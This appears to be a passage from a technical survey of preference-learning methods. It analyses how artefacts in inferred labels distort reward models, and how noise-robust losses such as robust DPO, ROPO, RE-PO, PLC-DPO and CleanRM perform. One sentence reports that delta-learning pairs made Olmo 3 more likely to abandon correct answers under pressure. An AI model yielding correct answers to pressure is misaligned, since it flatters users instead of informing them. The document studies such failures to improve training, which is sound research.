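| Helpfulness, 7B | 79 | 34 | 35 | 118 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 79 | 38 | 85 | 108 |
| Harmlessness, 7B | 68 | 27 | 42 | 67 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 68 | 31 | 78 | 73 |
| Outlines, 7B | 159 | 81 | 55 | 116 |
| Outlines, 30B | 159 | 59 | 89 | 139 |

With RLCD, only the helpfulness policies clearly wrote more than the starting model. The harmlessness policies wrote responses of about the same length, and the outlines became shorter, though the starting model's outlines were long mainly because bad formatting kept them running to the length limit.

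Imitation of the preferred responses still doesn't easily explain the helpfulness policy's length. The model trained to copy p+ responses produced 34 tokens on average with 7B data, which roughly indicates how long those responses were. A policy that only moved towards them would have become shorter than the starting model. RLCD's policy became longer, so its reward model probably gave higher scores for length, or for something that takes more words, well beyond the level in the preferred responses.

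One example supports Yang and colleagues' view that the longer answers were more helpful. When a user asked what Thomas Edison had invented, the imitation model answered only "The light bulb." RLCD's 7B policy wrote more than 100 words, naming the phonograph and several other inventions before repeatedly mentioning the light bulb again. Most people would find the longer answer more helpful, even if it needed editing. The reward model trained on human preferences also scored RLCD's answers higher for helpfulness, with an average of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for AI judging and −1.01 for the starting model.

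That is reasonable evidence that the extra length was partly useful, but it doesn't rule out an artefact. People, and reward models trained on their choices, may themselves favour longer answers, as Wu's reward model did even with the original labels. Comparing answers of equal length would help distinguish better content from a preference for length.

The 7B harmlessness policy's repetitive refusals are a clearer sign of narrowing. Its responses also varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 29 tokens, compared with 89 for the starting model. Refusing was often correct, so the reward model had learned something relevant to the task, but it had also learned to prefer particular ways of refusing.

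Delta learning's test with bold headings gives the cleanest evidence, because the researchers controlled the artefact. Training on a preference for three headings over two raised the average number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1. Imitation also produced more headings than its examples contained, but the excess was much smaller. Geng and colleagues found that training on responses with nine headings produced an average of 24.6, and training on responses with two produced 2.9.

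If the number of headings has no bearing on helpfulness, labels that always favour three headings over two will be wrong about helpfulness half the time, so a developer could not tell them from coin tosses by measuring their error rate. But these labels changed the model's style drastically because their errors all favoured three headings, whereas coin tosses would have taught it nothing consistent.

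### When shared mistakes outweigh the useful signal

Under Geng and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers, the student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s.

The left side is the useful signal, which comes from the difference in accuracy between the preferred teacher c and the rejected teacher r. The right side is the spurious signal, in which s measures how much the difference between the teachers' mistakes aligns with the student's own.

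Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. In this setting, the error rate is the angle between a classifier and the true direction, divided by 180 degrees, so the three angles are 36, 54 and 72 degrees, with cosines of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The useful signal is about 0.096, so the student can improve only if s is below 0.12.

Mistakes that both teachers make largely cancel, because training pushes the student towards one teacher and away from the other. The harmful mistakes are those the student shares with the preferred teacher but not with the rejected one. In the example, suppose that the rejected teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the student's. If the cosine between the student's mistakes and the preferred teacher's is above 0.25, the spurious signal outweighs the useful one and training makes the student worse from the start.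 That is only a modest overlap, since the cosine is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for mistakes in exactly the same direction.

Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies would help the student. But an artefact gives the mistakes a common direction, and adding dimensions does not help if the student and the preferred teacher already share a habit.

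The amount of training matters even when all the mistakes are unrelated. In the theorem's setting, the average update always points from the rejected teacher towards the preferred one, whatever the student has already learned. With the accuracies above, the student would peak at about 80.2%. It would lose the whole gain if training moved it about twice as far. If training continued indefinitely, its accuracy would approach 57%, which is lower than either teacher's. The theorem's simpler loss has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, unlike methods such as DPO.

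Even at its peak, the gain in this example is tiny. Geng and colleagues also found a small gain in one of their experiments with language models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of a 3B model raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2. Tülu 3 gained more than six points, and a result about linear classifiers cannot explain the size of that gain.

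The theorem helps more in explaining why delta-learning pairs made Olmo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. The model already had this fault to some extent, and the preferred teacher had it far more than the rejected one did. Under these conditions, the spurious signal reinforces an existing mistake.

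## Do noise-robust losses repair the learned reward?

A noise-robust loss is a training objective designed to learn the correct preferences even when some labels are flipped. It leaves the data unchanged and adjusts only how strongly each pair moves the scores, so a developer can try one by editing a few lines of code. Most of these losses come from work on DPO, but they can also be used to train a separate reward model because DPO fits its implicit reward to the labels in the same way.

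Let z be the score of the response marked better minus the other's score, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Reversing a label changes the sign of z, so ℓ(−z) is the pair's loss with the opposite label. The developer's estimate of the label error rate is ε, which must be below 50%.

### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges every label by minimising

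(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z).

Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing. It trains the model toward a probability of 1 − ε, instead of 100%, that the marked response is better. When all the labels on a pair agree, the ordinary loss keeps raising the marked response's reward lead over the other for as long as training continues. With ε at 10%, conservative DPO stops raising it at 2.2 points.

Label smoothing, as used in conservative DPO, limits overconfidence but does not correct for label errors. It pulls each recorded preference towards one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. Random errors have already pulled the average preference towards one half by the same factor. At an error rate of 31%, the errors alone reduce a two-point difference in reward to 0.6 points, and conservative DPO reduces it further to 0.2.

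Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO minimises

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the correct label on a pair would give a loss of ℓ(z). The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and the bracket then equals (1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z). The label is reversed with probability ε, and the bracket then equals (1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z). When these two values are averaged, weighted by their probabilities, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)ℓ(z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(z), the loss under the correct label.

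The proof assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being wrong. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of each label's gradient, so reversed labels also move the scores further in the wrong direction. The larger updates still help on average because most labels are correct.

In the main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They reversed each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. They also trained a reward model with each of the three losses and used it for PPO. The average reward was 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.78 with the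 ordinary loss.

### Symmetric losses and ROPO

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to know ε. Their method, SymPO, replaces ℓ with a symmetric loss, one whose values at z and −z always add up to the same constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), which falls from 1 to 0 as the lead grows. If L is such a loss, its average under random errors is

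(1 − ε) · L(z) + ε · L(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · L(z) + ε · K.

The errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimise it with or without them.

The drawback is that the scores no longer show how strong a preference is. The loss is lowest when the majority's choice outscores the other response by as much as possible, whether 55% or 95% of the labels on the pair agree. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting reward still ranks responses correctly. They also prove that a policy trained on any reward that ranks responses correctly improves on its starting point.

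They first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit usually counted as better. With 30% of the labels reversed at random, the sigmoid loss gave 80.9% accuracy and the ordinary loss 66.2%. With enough data, the ordinary loss can also recover the right order despite random errors, so its poor result here probably comes from memorising wrong labels over 100 passes through a small dataset.

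The differences were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset judged by GPT-4, after reversing 40% of the labels at random. GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answers to reference answers 60.7% of the time after training with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% after training with ordinary DPO. Robust DPO reached only 55.2%, even with the true error rate, so its near-perfect result on film reviews did not extend to this task.

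Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine the sigmoid loss with the ordinary one and then filter the data. Their loss is

[4α / (1 + α)²] · ℓ(z) + [4α² / (1 + α)²] · σ(−z).

Liang and colleagues usually set α to 14, giving the sigmoid part 14 times the weight of the ordinary part. Under the ordinary loss, a label's gradient grows the more the label contradicts the scores. Under ROPO, the gradient is largest when the two scores are nearly level and falls to a quarter of that when the label strongly contradicts them. Liang and colleagues prove that random errors do not change the best solution for the sigmoid part, but the ordinary part has no such guarantee.

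During training they repeatedly drop the pairs with the highest loss, usually 20% of the data, as probable errors. For each dropped pair, they use the model to generate new responses to the same request, then add a pair with an inferred label that ranks one of the original responses above a new one.

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts with 40% of labels reversed at random. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, its summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries 75.8% of the time with ROPO, compared with 52.6% for robust DPO, 49.6% for ordinary DPO and 49.4% for conservative DPO. Their breakdown on UltraFeedback at the same error rate suggests that the new loss contributed most to ROPO's gains, although they call filtering the most effective part of the method. The loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering then raised it further to 88.1%, and the added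 pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

The experiments that introduced these losses all added errors at random, regardless of what the responses contained.

### An annotator who always favours one model

SymPO comes with a lemma that seems to extend its protection to biased annotators. Consider again the hurried judge who errs in 5% of pairs where the first answer is better and in 20% where the second is. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label makes no difference to a reward model, because the score difference changes sign along with the label. A developer can therefore imagine swapping half the pairs at random. Afterwards, the better answer faces the same error rate in either position,

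π · ε₁ + (1 − π) · ε₂,

where π is the share of pairs in which the first answer was originally better, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates when the first or second answer is better. For the hurried judge, this is 12.5% if both cases are equally common. Errors that depend only on the true label thus become uniform, and a symmetric loss can handle them.

Nishimori and colleagues illustrate such errors with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. This annotator follows the larger-model rule, so a lemma that covered this annotator would also cover inferred labels. If GPT-4's answer is better in 70% of pairs, the formula gives a uniform error rate of 30%, which looks harmless.

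The lemma does not cover this annotator. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, the error rate is 0% when the first answer is better and 100% when the second is, but the lemma requires both rates to be below 50%. Shuffling cannot fix this, because a reader can often tell from the text which model wrote which answer. A reward model that recognises GPT-4's style can predict the labels even on pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse. Shuffling works for the hurried judge only if the original order is unrelated to the content of the answers.

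Making the source of a response harder to recognise would not necessarily help. If nothing in the text indicates the source, the labels are random with respect to the text, and the reward model learns nothing. If quality is the only clue to the source, a symmetric loss finds the right order, so the danger comes from other clues. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real labelling errors often depend on content and leave this to future work. The case they mention, mistakes between similar responses, is fairly mild.

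### The stock-opening example under each loss

In the stock-opening example, 31% of the labels on pairs that differ in quality are wrong. Suppose the developer knows this rate exactly and gives it to each loss.

If a share q of the labels on a given kind of pair favours the first response, conservative DPO trains the model towards a preference of q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, and robust DPO trains it towards (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table uses the unrounded error rate of 30.8%.

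| First response against second | Labels for the first | Conservative DPO's target | Robust DPO's target | Ahead under a symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with the opening, bad without | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.73 | Good |
| Good against bad, both or neither with the opening | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.00 | Good |
| Bad with the opening, good without | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1.48 | Bad |

Robust DPO works as intended in the middle row, where the opening gives no clue and the actual error rate is 31%. There, the loss recovers the certainty that the good response is better. It fails in the last row, where 88% of the labels are wrong.

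Conservative DPO lowers the preference for the bad response from 0.88 to 0.64, but the bad response still scores higher. It also makes the opening more important relative to quality. Fitted to all the pairs at once, the scores give 0.68 points for the opening and 0.16 for being good, a ratio of more than four to one, compared with 3.4 to one under the ordinary loss.

For robust DPO, the target of 1.48 is impossible as a probability. If z is the bad response's lead, the average loss on these pairs is 1.48 · ℓ(z) − 0.48 · ℓ(−z), which has no minimum. It falls from −0.8 at a lead of two points to −2.4 at five and −4.8 at ten. The ordinary loss would have settled at a lead of 1.96 points, but robust DPO keeps widening the lead until something else stops the training. This happens because robust DPO corrects for an assumed 31% label error rate, which turns near-unanimous labels into an even stronger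 estimate of the true preference.

A symmetric loss and ROPO's loss both keep the order that most labels give, which is wrong here. Taking this kind of pair alone, the reward model would end up scoring the bad response 4.5 points above the better one.

ROPO's filter makes the problem worse. Once the scores follow the majority order, 9% of all pairs have labels that contradict the scores. These pairs have the highest losses, so dropping 20% of the data removes them all. That eliminates 36% of the wrong labels, including every wrong label on pairs where the opening gives no clue. But it also removes every correct label on pairs where the good response lacks the opening and the bad one has it, which raises the share of wrong labels on those pairs from 88% to 100%.

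Tuning ε would not fix these methods, because each applies the same rate to every pair, while preserving the order requires errors to be in the minority on every kind of pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. If the held-out labels are also inferred, this test should favour an ε of zero, because the Bradley–Terry model already predicts the source of these responses well.

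### Ignoring outliers and preparing for the worst case

A loss might do better if it ignored badly wrong labels altogether. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that a reversed label keeps some influence under ordinary, conservative and robust DPO, however strongly it contradicts the scores. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

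−(1 + γ) · σ(z)^γ + γ · σ(z)^(1+γ),

and a label's influence fades to zero as it contradicts the scores more and more. The proof assumes that a correctly trained model would give reversed labels almost no probability.

At γ = 2, the default of Fujisawa and colleagues, the formula becomes −3σ(z)² + 2σ(z)³. Its values at z and −z always add up to −1, so it is a symmetric loss. A reward model trained with it therefore also keeps the majority order in the stock-opening example and learns to ignore the correct labels.

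Hölder-DPO did well when Fujisawa and colleagues reversed labels at random. With 40% of the labels reversed in a multilingual dialogue dataset, a 12-billion-parameter model had a GPT-4 win rate of 64.7% when trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.2% with ordinary DPO and 59.9% with robust DPO.

Hölder-DPO also found the reversed labels almost perfectly in Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. Reversed labels are easy to spot there because they favour text that does not read like GPT-4's, so the loss may be detecting labels that favour the wrong source. Inferred labels favour the expected source even when its response is worse, so this result is weaker evidence that the loss would find their errors.

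Distributionally robust methods train for the worst case among all datasets within some distance of the real one. They differ in what they vary. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) varies the requests, which guards against unfamiliar requests but not against wrong labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the preference probabilities, arguing that they are the main source of uncertainty. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) has a setting that reduces the influence of pairs that look doubtful. *TPO* (2026) varies preferences, requests and the weights of different groups. Its preference part adds a penalty that stops leads from growing without limit.

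Such a penalty would prevent the runaway lead that robust DPO produces, but guarding against the worst case cannot reverse the preference when most labels favor the bad response. Suppose a method guards against errors of up to 0.2 in the recorded preference. For the pair at 0.88, the worst case is 0.68, so the bad response still leads. If the method guards against errors of 0.38 or more, the possible preferences include 0.5, and the safest choice is to score both responses equally. A tie would be an improvement for this pair, but the method would also erase the difference between good and bad responses that both have the opening, where the recorded preference is only 0.69.

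### A test with content-dependent errors

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested several of these losses with label errors that depended on the responses. A randomly chosen formula gave each pair an error score based on features such as the responses' lengths, their probability under the model and the difference between their implicit rewards. The researchers reversed the label on every pair that scored above a threshold and left the other labels unchanged.

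They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on Golden HH and measured how often its implicit reward ranked untouched test pairs correctly:

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 98.1% |
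| 30% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

A model that learned the pattern of errors perfectly would have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in the last four rows, if the test pairs resembled the training pairs. Ordinary DPO and the robust losses came close to these figures, except that robust DPO did modestly better at the two lower rates. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, the robust losses reached 64.0% to 66.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, again within two points of ordinary DPO's 65.0%.

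The robust losses had a larger effect on the text the models wrote. When 40% of the labels in Golden HH were reversed, responses from ordinary DPO beat those of the starting model only 27% of the time, while responses from conservative DPO, robust DPO and ROPO won between 49% and 54% of the time. The robust losses prevented most of the damage, but the trained models were hardly better than before training.

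The method that Xu and colleagues propose, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own error rate ε(x) and minimises

−log[(1 − ε(x)) · σ(z) + ε(x) · σ(−z)].

When ε(x) is above 50%, the loss favours the response labelled as rejected. With correct error rates and enough data, training on the flawed labels would give the same result as training on correct ones. FA-DPO estimates each label's reliability during training. The test suited FA-DPO well because the errors came from the same kind of formula that it fits, although the researchers let it use only the length features.

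The features also stay the same when the two responses change places, so they can show that one response is much longer than the other, but not that the longer one is marked better. In the example of the stock-opening artefact, a feature of this kind could separate pairs where exactly one response has the opening from pairs where both or neither do, but the error rate is 31% in both groups. Within the first group, the error rate is 3% when the good response has the opening and 88% when the bad one does, and the feature cannot distinguish these cases. FA-DPO would need a feature that shows which response has the opening, and the experiment did not test whether FA-DPO could learn the right correction from such a feature.

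Pan and colleagues take another approach to content-dependent errors with SelectiveRM, which learns from ratings of single responses. It compares each rating with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and leaves out a set share of the data where the two differ most. They prove an upper limit on the true loss for the examples that remain, but the limit includes the error rate among those examples. If the "helpful" prompt adds the same opening to thousands of weak answers, their labels will be consistent, and the method will probably keep them.

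### Where these losses help

If a script bug swaps the responses in a random 10% of the pairs, robust DPO with ε set to 10%, or a symmetric loss, could undo most of the damage. Robust DPO would recover the log density ratio, which is what a bug-free script would have produced, so it would solve the problem for a developer who was happy with those scores.

A loss that protects against random errors may also indirectly reduce the influence of artefacts. It might help the reward model learn more of the subtle signs of quality that random errors probably hid in Wu's experiments, though Wu did not test this.

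The other benefit is protection against overfitting when the two sources are easy to tell apart. Conservative DPO caps how far one response's score can lead another's, which reduces the reward for drifting far towards an artefact. In the stock-opening example with β at 1, replacing the ordinary scores with those from conservative DPO would lower the share of responses with the opening from 94% to 66%, and the share of good responses from 69% to 54%. A stronger drift penalty on the ordinary scores could give the same 66% with slightly more good responses, about 55%.

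Some recent work treats consistent bias as a separate problem from noise. In a synthetic test, *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a teacher whose reward is tilted away from the true one in a fixed direction. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, corrects biased synthetic preferences with a small set of high-quality human labels, instead of smoothing the labels or preparing for the worst case. The human labels provide a record of quality that does not depend on the source, which the robust losses lack.

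## Can the error rate be estimated and corrected pair by pair?

A developer who knew the error rate for each kind of pair could correct the labels with simple arithmetic, but estimating those rates is hard.

### Correcting with a noise transition matrix

With two possible labels, the noise transition matrix has four entries. For the hurried judge, who errs in 5% of the pairs where answer A (shown first) is better and in 20% of those where B is, it looks like this:

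| | Judge records A | Judge records B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 95% | 5% |
| B is better | 20% | 80% |

Forward correction keeps the recorded labels and adjusts the reward model's prediction before comparing it with them. Suppose the model scores A two points higher, which implies an 88% chance that A is better. The judge should then record A with probability 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.20, or 86%. If the judge recorded B, the loss is 1.97 instead of the usual 2.13, and the label's gradient on the scores is 64% as large as it would be without the correction. If A were five points ahead, the gradient would be only 9% as large, because a judge error would be the more likely explanation for the label. With the right matrix and enough data, training gives the same scores as correct labels would.

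The same method could in principle repair the stock-opening example. Take pairs that differ in quality and in which only A begins with "Great question!" If A is better, the script marks A as better 97% of the time. If B is better, the script still marks A as better 88% of the time. The label hardly depends on quality, but it does depend on it slightly, and that is enough for the correction to work. If q is the share of labels that favour A in some group of these pairs, the share in which A really is better is

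(q − 0.877) / (0.973 − 0.877).

Dividing by such a small number magnifies errors, so an error of one percentage point in q or in the matrix changes the result by about ten points. For example, when 92% of the labels favour A, the formula gives 45% as the share of pairs in which A is ahead, and when 93% do, it gives 55%.

### Anchor points and trusted samples

An anchor point is an example whose true label is almost certain. If A is clearly better than B, any label favouring B must be an error, so the share of such labels gives the error rate. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions anchor points among the standard ways of finding a matrix without clean labels. Another is to assume that similar examples have the same true label, so disagreement between neighbours reveals the errors. These methods generally assume that one matrix holds for the whole dataset.

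Anchors are usually found by training a model on the recorded labels and taking the examples it predicts most confidently. With inferred labels, those are the examples whose source is easiest to recognise. In the stock-opening example, they are the pairs with a good response that has the opening and a bad one that lacks it. The labels on these pairs are 97% consistent, so the developer would estimate an error rate of 3% when the actual rate is 31%. Choosing anchors by hand would avoid this mistake, but those anchors would be obvious cases, and the error rate measured on them may not hold for the rest.

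The developer can estimate the error rate more directly from a trusted sample, by drawing pairs at random, having careful judges compare them and counting how often the inferred label was wrong. With 400 pairs that differ in quality, an estimated error rate of 31% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Only 52% of the pairs in the example differ in quality, so the judges would have to read about 770 pairs to find 400 that do.

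The developer has to sort the rejudged pairs by the right feature to see how the errors are spread. Of the 400 pairs, about 90 would have the opening only in the bad response, and the error rate for those 90 would be 88%, give or take 3.4 points. The sample is therefore large enough if the developer thinks to check the opening. Someone who checks dozens of features will also find a few that seem to matter by chance, so it is worth confirming any suspected feature on a fresh sample.

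### Why the inferred labels cannot reveal their own errors

Without trusted labels, no amount of data settles the matter. The share of labels that favour a response depends on both the true preference and the error rate. More data measures that share more precisely, but one number cannot determine two unknowns. Consider a bad response with the opening against a good one without it, where 88% of the labels favour the bad response. At least three accounts fit:

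| What the developer wants | True preference for the bad response | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 0% | 88% |
| The opening | 100% | 12% |
| Whatever distinguishes p+ from p− | 88% | None |

The data, including the labels, are identical in all three cases. The developer knows that a stock phrase does not make an answer helpful, but the labels don't contain that information. In the CleanRM paper, Pan and colleagues accept that error rates that vary between examples are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone".

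Choosing the interpretation of the labels that implies the fewest errors makes things worse, because it favors the opening over quality. If the labels are meant to indicate quality, 31% of those on pairs that differ in quality are wrong. If they are meant to indicate the opening, only 6% of those on pairs that differ in the opening are wrong.

The developer needs something besides the inferred labels to break the tie. One option is to make an assumption about the errors, for example that they are equally likely on all pairs, or that most labels are right on every kind of pair. Both assumptions are false here, and relying on the majority of labels would again favour the opening. Another option is to decide in advance that a particular feature has no value. If the developer decides this about the opening, pairs in which both responses have it, or neither does, can be used to compare quality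 fairly, and 69% of the labels on those pairs favour the good response. This works only for artefacts somebody has thought of. Trusted labels can be used without identifying the artefacts first, but they have to cover the kinds of pair on which the errors occur.

### RE-PO: a confidence for each label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each label is to be right while the model trains. They treat every annotator as having a reliability η, the share of that annotator's labels that are correct. If the model currently gives the marked response a probability p of being better, the confidence in the label is

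w = p · η / [p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η)].

The training loss then counts the label with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w. After each batch, RE-PO moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in that annotator's labels. Alternating between estimating unknown values and refitting the model is called expectation–maximisation, and statisticians have used it to estimate annotators' reliability since the 1970s.

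Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts. The data did not record who gave each label, so they treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 28.5% with ordinary DPO, 28.1% with Robust DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO. RE-PO's gain depends heavily on the settings. It reached 35.5% when the reliability started at 0.9, but only 30.9% to 31.4% when it started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 36.7% to 41.1%.

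The reliability estimates provably converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, and in a test with artificial noise they tracked the true reliabilities closely. With inferred labels, though, that match is missing, because the script is the only annotator and p comes from a model trained on the script's own labels. When DPO training begins, the policy and the starting model are identical, so p is 50% for every pair and the first confidences equal the initial guess about reliability.

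The Bradley–Terry model fits labels from a single pair of prompts exactly, so the best-fitting reliability is 100%, which makes RE-PO identical to ordinary DPO. Fixing the reliability at its true value of 69% would not help. Starting from the ordinary scores, RE-PO would assign 94% confidence to a wrong label that favours the bad response with the opening, and 24% to a correct label that favours the good response without it. Further training would widen the gap. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to give incorrect labels high confidence.

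RE-PO might be more useful when labels come from several sources. A developer could treat each of RLCD's 16 harmlessness prompt pairs as a separate annotator with its own reliability. This might reveal a prompt pair that contradicts the others, but not a bias that all 16 share.

### PLC-DPO: keep, reverse or treat as a tie

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for pairs in which neither response is better. It takes the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favors the response labeled better, subtracts the recent average margin, and divides by the recent standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is correct, a strongly negative result as evidence that it is flipped, and a result near zero as evidence of a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that add up to one and uses them to combine the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reversed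 label, and a loss that pulls the two responses' scores together. Training starts with plain DPO, and the loss for pairs without clear evidence stays close to plain DPO afterwards.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with ordinary DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. A reward model scored PLC-DPO's answers higher 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the gains Cao and colleagues found.

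They also swapped the responses at random in 5% to 30% of the pairs before training Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 30% of the pairs swapped, PLC-DPO beat a model trained by DPO on the original labels 61.9% of the time on the Vicuna questions. ROPO beat the same model 56.9% of the time, and RE-PO 38.8%. Each figure has a standard error of roughly five points because there are only 80 Vicuna questions. However, PLC-DPO came first at all four error rates.

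Cho and colleagues tested whether checking labels against the method's own model merely confirms that model's existing preferences. With 20% of the labels swapped, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for swapped pairs and 0.20 for the others. A swapped pair had a higher weight than an unswapped one 73% of the time. On unmodified data, the weight also predicted fairly well where an independent reward model would disagree with the label. These results show that the margin helps identify random swaps. They are weaker evidence that it helps identify systematic errors, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the policy and the starting model share such errors.

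In the stock-opening example with the ideal scores, the average margin is 1.83 points and the standard deviation is 1.67. If the good response lacks the opening and the bad one has it, a correct label has a margin of −1.96, which is 2.3 standard deviations below the average. PLC-DPO would very probably classify this label as flipped and train the model towards the bad response, which is worse than ignoring the label. Wrong labels on the same kind of pair have almost exactly the average margin, so they would not look flipped. But PLC-DPO would also reverse many of the wrong labels on pairs where the opening gives no clue.

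### Optimal transport and the noise in public datasets

SelectiveRM, the method for ratings of single responses, uses optimal transport to choose which ratings to drop. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching two collections with the least total mismatch. Here the collections are the responses with their recorded ratings and the responses with the model's predictions. The mismatch between two items is the distance between the responses' meanings plus the gap between rating and prediction. Pan and colleagues match only part of the data, so the examples with the largest mismatch are dropped.

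The developer has to decide how much of the data to leave out. Pan and colleagues set this share with Cleanlab, the detector whose estimates for public datasets ranged from 1.4% to 48%. Cleanlab flags labels that a trained model rates as unlikely. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 39% in HH-RLHF, while Wu's estimate for HH-RLHF was only 10% to 15%. The data format may explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have checked each response separately. A detector would then flag a correct label if a response lost its comparison but still looked good by itself.

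SelectiveRM did well when Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it explained 77% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 64% for ordinary training. But the flips occurred at a fixed rate for good and bad responses, so most labels on any group of similar responses remained correct. That may not be true of inferred labels. If a script rates every p+ response as good and every p− response as bad, 73% of the bad responses with the stock opening are rated good. The other 27% are rated correctly, but they would be discarded first because they disagree with the labels on similar responses. Pan and colleagues warn of trouble if an adversary makes the noise resemble genuine patterns, but contrasting prompts can produce such noise without an adversary.

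### CleanRM: calibrating the rates with a few clean labels

The same group's later method, CleanRM, replaces agreement within the noisy data with a comparison against clean labels. It also rates single responses. A small network predicts two error rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response carries a "bad" label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one carries a "good" label. If r is the recorded label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

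(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)).

CleanRM adjusts the network so that the responses paired with their corrected labels resemble the clean set as closely as possible, again measured by optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with a loss that equals the clean loss on average if the estimated error rates are correct.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of each dataset clean, which would be nearly 6,000 labels for PKU-SafeRLHF, and flipped labels in the rest. The chance of a flip depended on the score from another reward model, so errors were more common on some responses than on others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that each method explained. A negative value means the method did worse than predicting the average every time.

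| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| GLC, one matrix from clean labels | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| TrainRef, clean labels as a reference | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The benefit of clean labels came from using them to find where the errors were. GLC used them to estimate a single matrix and did worse than SelectiveRM, which had no clean labels. When Pan and colleagues gave CleanRM one error rate for all responses, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. The benefit also carried over to policies. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 79% of the HarmBench jailbreak prompts after training against CleanRM's scores, compared with 67% after training against an uncorrected reward model's scores.

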